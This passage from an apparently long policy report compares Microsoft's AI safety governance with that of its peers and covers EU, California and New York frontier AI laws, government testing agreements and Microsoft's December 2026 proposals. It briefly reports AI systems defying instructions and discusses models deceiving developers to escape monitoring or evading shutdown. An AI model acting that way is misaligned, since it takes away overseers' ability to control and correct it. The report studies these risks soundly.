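Both companies have disclosed more than Microsoft has about who decides. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, so the details may have changed.

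Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its 2025 framework required an "appropriate" governance body to accept the safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a danger threshold. In April 2025 the company described two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-led by the company's chief operating officer and a senior responsibility director, reviews projects. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures for the most advanced systems.

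| | Microsoft | Anthropic, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a high-risk model | Executive Officers or their delegates, unnamed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body that accepts the safety case |
| Who must hear before release | Nobody specified | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nobody outside the company |
| Are they separate from the model's builders? | Required only when choosing outside evaluators | No; the officer was also chief science officer | Partly; senior laboratory staff lead the councils |

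Neither company gave an outsider a veto. Jared Kaplan was already Anthropic's chief science officer when he became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so he had a direct interest in its research. The people who would probably make the decision at Microsoft are less involved in training runs than Kaplan was. Anthropic's advantage was that everyone knew who was responsible, and directors would learn of a risky decision before it took effect. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, is closer to an independent veto than anything at the other three companies.

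In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to verify safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators would not be able to stop a model, but executives might hesitate to ignore a warning that could become public. Suleyman told Herrera that companies should tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are, but he listed obstacles to embedding evaluators, such as finding a neutral organisation and agreeing on what the evaluators would do. These are real problems, but OpenAI started a pilot two months later without waiting for the industry to solve them.

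### Executives or an independent veto?

One good reason to let executives decide is that they can act quickly. If a released model starts helping people break into hospitals, someone has to withdraw it within hours, and a committee of outsiders may take days to meet. Executives can also order engineers to build better safeguards or delay a product that depends on the model, while an outside reviewer can usually only say no. And a single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible than a committee whose members can all claim to have had doubts.

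Microsoft gets only part of this benefit. Its executives can act quickly, but a decision by an unnamed officer or delegate does not create clear accountability, at least to people outside the company. Speed also matters much more for stopping a model than for releasing one, because few people would be harmed if a new version of Copilot arrived two weeks late.

An independent veto would mainly protect against conflicts of interest. Even honest executives may favor the more convenient interpretation of an ambiguous test result when customers are waiting for a model. An outsider with no stake in the launch would find it easier to insist on another test.

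But a reviewer with a veto might block too many models, because they would be blamed for a disaster and get little credit for a useful product. Suppose a reviewer misses one dangerous model in five and wrongly blocks one safe model in ten. If Microsoft required approval from two such reviewers, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% of dangerous models would get through (0.2 × 0.2) instead of 20%, but the safe models blocked would rise from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Requiring both approvals is probably worthwhile for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not for a transcription model.

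The numbers also hold only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both read the same report from Microsoft's testers, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the second approval will add very little protection. An outside reviewer at Microsoft would need access to the model and freedom to run new tests. Otherwise, the reviewer would have to decide whether to veto the model using evidence chosen by the people the veto was supposed to check.

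## Which outside rules bind Microsoft as a developer?

Until October 2025 the main outside limit on Microsoft's AI development was its contract with OpenAI, which capped the size of the models it could train. Public law has since replaced the contract as the main limit. The European Union, California and New York allow a company to train models of any size, but require it to assess the dangers, explain how it manages them and report serious incidents. As of December 2026, only the EU's rules clearly bind Microsoft as a developer, because its largest known model is probably too small for the two American laws to apply.

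### The three laws

The table gives the main terms of the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in 2026. The EU column includes the Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they comply with the AI Act.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
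| Compute test | More than 10²⁵ FLOP for the safety duties | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million a year for most duties | More than $500 million a year for most duties |
| Safety framework | Goes to the EU's AI Office | Public, and the developer must follow it | Public, and the developer must follow it |
| Risk assessment | Before release and throughout the model's life | Public summary at release | Public summary at release |
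| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Required under the Code, with exceptions | Developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | Developer must disclose how far it used outsiders |
| Start | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
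| Enforcer | European Commission, through the AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties differ greatly for a company of Microsoft's size. Its revenue in the year to June 2025 was about $282 billion, so a 3% fine would be about $8.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million, roughly two minutes of Microsoft's revenue.

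#### The EU's two levels

A lighter set of EU duties already applies to MAI-Thinking-1. Under the Commission's guidelines, a language model generally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Article 53 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

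The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and Article 55 adds safety duties for such models. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

MAI-Thinking-1 is probably just below this threshold. However, recital 111 of the Act counts the generation of synthetic data as training compute, and Microsoft disclosed that earlier versions of the model had generated much of its post-training data. The compute used to generate that data should be included in the total, which brings the model closer to the threshold.

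The Commission can also place a smaller model in the higher level if its abilities or reach are comparable. The Act presumes a large reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A Microsoft model could easily pass that mark, though reach is only one of several criteria.

The Code spells out the general obligations in Article 55. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, the signatory must set risk tiers or another criterion for acceptable risk. Microsoft's framework still has no levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation. Once the company sells a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe, "studying and progressing methods" will be hard to defend as an acceptance criterion.

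#### The American thresholds

California's law applies to a developer that has itself used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, or has started a training run in which it intends to use that much. Microsoft therefore would not become a frontier developer merely by fine-tuning one of OpenAI's largest models.

Microsoft's largest known in-house model, MAI-Base-2, took about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the estimate used earlier. At the same efficiency, the 16,000 chips reported by Le Monde Informatique would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days instead of 38. About 61,000 chips would reach it in 38 days. Microsoft has ample resources for either run. Because intent to reach that level counts, the law would apply from the first day of training.

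New York's legislature originally passed a much stricter bill that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, cut the fines and brought most of the text into line with California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

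### Which duties begin before release?

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. The laws differ in how much a developer must do before anyone outside the company can use the model.

The EU's rules depend on whether the developer puts the model on the European market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. But under recital 114, developers should manage systemic risk over a model's entire life, and under the Code, signatories set points during development when they will run lighter tests. The most natural reading of these provisions together is that a company planning to sell a model in Europe has to build the assessment into training, because otherwise it cannot produce the required report on release day.

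Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers plan their compute in advance, so Microsoft must have known before the 38-day training run began that MAI-Base-2 would pass this threshold. If Microsoft meant to sell the model in Europe, the notification was probably due during training.

A model that Microsoft uses only internally may fall entirely outside the EU's rules. Recital 97 of the AI Act excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. If Microsoft kept its strongest model for writing training code and designing experiments, it could argue that this work is not "essential" to the resulting products, though that is debatable.

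California deals with internal use much more directly. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which can happen entirely inside a laboratory. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

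Microsoft's current framework would fit these requirements badly because it is unclear on internal use and has no threshold for loss of control. Microsoft would have to clarify the first and add the second before starting a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or rely on a very generous reading by the attorney general.

California's public report on a new model, with its summary of risk assessments, is due only at release.

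### What Microsoft has signed and published

Microsoft signed the whole EU Code. The Commission lists the company as a signatory without restriction, but lists xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. Microsoft also ticked the box for signatories in its data summary for MAI-Thinking-1, but that question concerns copyright, so the answer does not by itself show that Microsoft signed the safety chapter.

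That data summary is the clearest example of Microsoft doing what one of these laws requires. It is dated 12 August 2026, the day Microsoft put the model on the EU market. It lists the kinds of data used, names Bingbot as the crawler and discloses that Microsoft trained partly on conversations of Copilot users who had not opted out. It does not give the training compute, which the EU's rules on public summaries do not require.

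Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives much less detail. It refers readers to the technical report for most subjects, and its entries for training time, supported languages and acceptable use read "The provider has not supplied this information." This is poor documentation but not necessarily a breach, because the Act lets developers give their technical documentation to regulators and business customers without publishing it.

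There is no public sign that Microsoft notified the Commission about MAI-Base-2. The company does not have to announce a notification, although the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The framework and model reports that signatories send to the AI Office may also stay confidential.

California's main standing requirement for large frontier developers is to publish a framework. Microsoft has published one, though it probably did not have to, since no model of its own is known to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. For the same reason, it owed no public risk report on MAI-Thinking-1. If Microsoft sends assessments of internal use to the state, outsiders will not see them, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. New York's requirements begin in January.

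### How the laws decide what Microsoft tests

Since February 2026, Microsoft has used its framework to screen mainly the models that frontier laws cover. This is circular because California's law requires covered developers to keep the promises in their own frameworks, while Microsoft's main promises are about models that the laws cover. The laws don't protect against risks from models below their thresholds, and in most cases Microsoft doesn't screen those models either.

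Even the framework's fine-tuning rule seems to come from the EU. The European Commission's guidelines use the same one-third fraction, and the same fallback for large models, to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties.

Several bodies can therefore change Microsoft's safety testing without consulting its safety staff. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶ to keep pace with the industry, MAI-Base-2 would fall below the main trigger without becoming any less dangerous, as would every other model Microsoft is known to have trained. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to that state's definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature may adopt them.

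Congress could have a larger effect. Microsoft names the three laws only as examples, so a federal law would automatically bring new models into the screen. But if Congress also overrode the state laws and covered only a handful of models, the American part of the trigger would cover fewer models. Microsoft lobbies on such laws, so its policy staff indirectly influence what its testers have to examine.

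The arrangement has two benefits, though Microsoft could have had both while also keeping its own trigger. Legislatures change thresholds in public, whereas a company can quickly rewrite its own criteria. A single set of definitions also means engineers don't have to run nearly identical tests under different rules.

### Testing agreements with the US and UK governments

On 5 May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with two government bodies that test advanced AI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both agreements appear to be voluntary.

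The American agreement goes further. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI will evaluate models before their public release and can continue afterward. Google DeepMind and xAI signed similar agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make them, and testers can find this out only from a version that doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use information about weapons that they would not share with a company. Such tests would cover much of what Microsoft AI left out of its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1.

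Microsoft's agreement with the British institute is closer to a research programme. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards, and studies of how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, but does not mention access to unreleased models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes both agreements together as including work to test "Microsoft's frontier models", so the British agreement may cover more than AISI's short notice lists.

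None of the three announcements names an MAI model. "Microsoft's frontier models" probably means the MAI family, since Microsoft has few other candidates and OpenAI's models belong to OpenAI. But a medium-sized model may not count as frontier, and the same uncertainty affects Microsoft's own framework. MAI-Thinking-1 came out four weeks after the agreements, and its model card mentions no government testing. CAISI may have tested it, or a later model, without either side saying so.

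The announcements also don't describe any power for CAISI to delay a release. CAISI can warn Microsoft about a model, but Microsoft can still sell it. The European Commission has the strongest outside power over MAI models, because it can order a developer to restrict a model in the EU or withdraw it. The conditions that state attorneys general imposed on OpenAI don't give anyone similar power over Microsoft.

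### What Microsoft proposed in December 2026

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft asked Congress for much stronger rules than any of these. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that "AI is slipping beyond our control" and called for a bipartisan law in the first half of 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*). Smith said that AI systems had defied instructions during the year and that attackers using AI had taken services offline. Goldman (2026), in the CNN report *Microsoft calls for urgent action to legally restrict AI before a 'crisis'*, called this the most urgent plea yet from a big technology company.

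The accompanying paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait*, sets out three layers of testing, in which companies test their own models, qualified third parties assess them independently, and governments test for the gravest risks. Microsoft wants outside scrutiny to increase with risk, and government testing to be compulsory before release at what it calls the "true frontier". It also wants the government to have the power to halt the release of a frontier model it considers too dangerous, which neither the state laws nor the CAISI agreement provides. Constantin reports that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download, to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet.

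That exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. A company can withdraw a hosted model or add a filter after something goes wrong, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. If an open-weight model ever reached the frontier, it would need testing before release more than a hosted model would.

#### Limits on autonomous AI research

Microsoft also proposes graduated limits on AI that does AI research. People could keep using AI to assist research they direct, but safeguards and restrictions would increase as systems became more capable and worked more independently. For instance, a model that suggests ten experiments for a scientist to choose from would face few restrictions, while one that designs, trains and launches its own successor would face the strictest. The paper's summary does not specify the thresholds between levels of restriction.

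Smith would ban private companies from developing AI tools for cracking encryption and from letting AI systems improve themselves autonomously with no cap on compute. Suleyman has confirmed that Microsoft is itself pursuing recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if people keep directing the work and compute is capped, but a law would have to define both conditions, and a compute cap is far easier to check than human direction.

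Smith also suggested that lawmakers consider capping the compute private companies use at the absolute frontier. Such a cap would also bind Microsoft's competitors, unlike the one in its old contract with OpenAI. Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the compute might belong "in a national lab rather than at a company like Microsoft".

For less extreme cases, Microsoft wants the government to have powers in place beforehand. Officials would first demand information, tests or monitoring, and could then restrict access to computing power. The paper also calls for every AI agent to have an identifiable owner and permissions limited to its task, and for high-risk systems to have an external "safety brake" that can pause or shut them down. Putting the brake outside the model is sensible because a model that evades control may also fail to stop when instructed.

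Microsoft is less specific about its own obligations. One chapter of the paper covers how it is expanding its testing and evaluation capacity. The executive summary lists many duties for governments but contains no promise that Microsoft will hold back an MAI model until a government has tested it.

### Would Microsoft's own models need government testing?

Current MAI models would probably not count as "frontier-defining", Microsoft's term for the models that need direct public scrutiny. The paper's summary gives no compute figure or benchmark for the term. The stated reason for the scrutiny is that such models may have novel capabilities and less understood risks, which suggests that the term covers models that advance the frontier, not ones that follow closely behind.

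By Microsoft's own figures, its general models trail the leading models. Faisal reported that Microsoft's newest base model came close to GPT-5.6 Sol on log-perplexity but trailed OpenAI's latest models. Microsoft AI advertises that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 96% of that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

MAI Cyber 2 Flash is a harder case because it reportedly beat GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity. If a model counts as frontier when it leads in one dangerous field, this one may qualify, and CAISI would have good reason to test it. The model would be exempt if the law applied only to models with high general ability.

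A rule aimed at frontier models also doesn't account for price. Microsoft AI offers MAI Code 2 at 5% of the price of Opus 5.5, so a criminal with a fixed budget could make about twenty times as many attempts. If an attack needs only one success, the extra attempts could easily outweigh a 4% gap in quality. Microsoft acknowledges in the paper that powerful capabilities will spread beyond the frontier, and relies mostly on stronger defences, such as faster repair of software flaws, to deal with them.

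Someone would also have to decide which models are at the frontier. 凤凰网 reported that Suleyman told staff Microsoft had privately compared its base model with OpenAI's, using technical information it holds about OpenAI's models. A government without similar access would have to rely on what the companies chose to tell it, at least until it had tested all the models.

### Does Microsoft follow its own proposals?

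Endicott (2026) criticized the five proposals on the day of the announcement. The Windows Central article, *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, finds "glaring double standards" in them. Endicott also thinks the campaign looks like an attempt to stop smaller rivals from catching up.

The second charge seems weak against the testing rule. Reuters' *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) describes the requirement as one for the most advanced models. A small company is unlikely to train one of those, and Microsoft would exempt the open-weight models that many smaller developers release. If anything, the rule would first affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would have to wait for government tests while Microsoft sold slightly weaker models at a lower price. The charge is more plausible against the proposed identity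 checks on customers, since a large cloud provider can absorb their cost more easily than a small one.

The charge of double standards is stronger. Microsoft wants graduated limits on autonomous AI research, but its own framework has no threshold for such research short of full automation. It warns that AI could escape human control, but has set no threshold for loss of control. It also calls for independent assessment, but released MAI-Thinking-1 without publishing any test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

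Microsoft can fairly reply that it asked for compulsory testing only at the frontier, which its own models have not reached, and that it has already agreed to voluntary testing by CAISI. A company may also support a rule for everyone that it would not adopt alone. If government tests take three months, a developer that waits for them will lose customers to competitors that don't. The public gains little if those customers switch to an untested model.

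But that reply applies only to delays. Microsoft would lose hardly any sales by defining "loss of control" or by saying whether CAISI had tested a particular MAI model before release.
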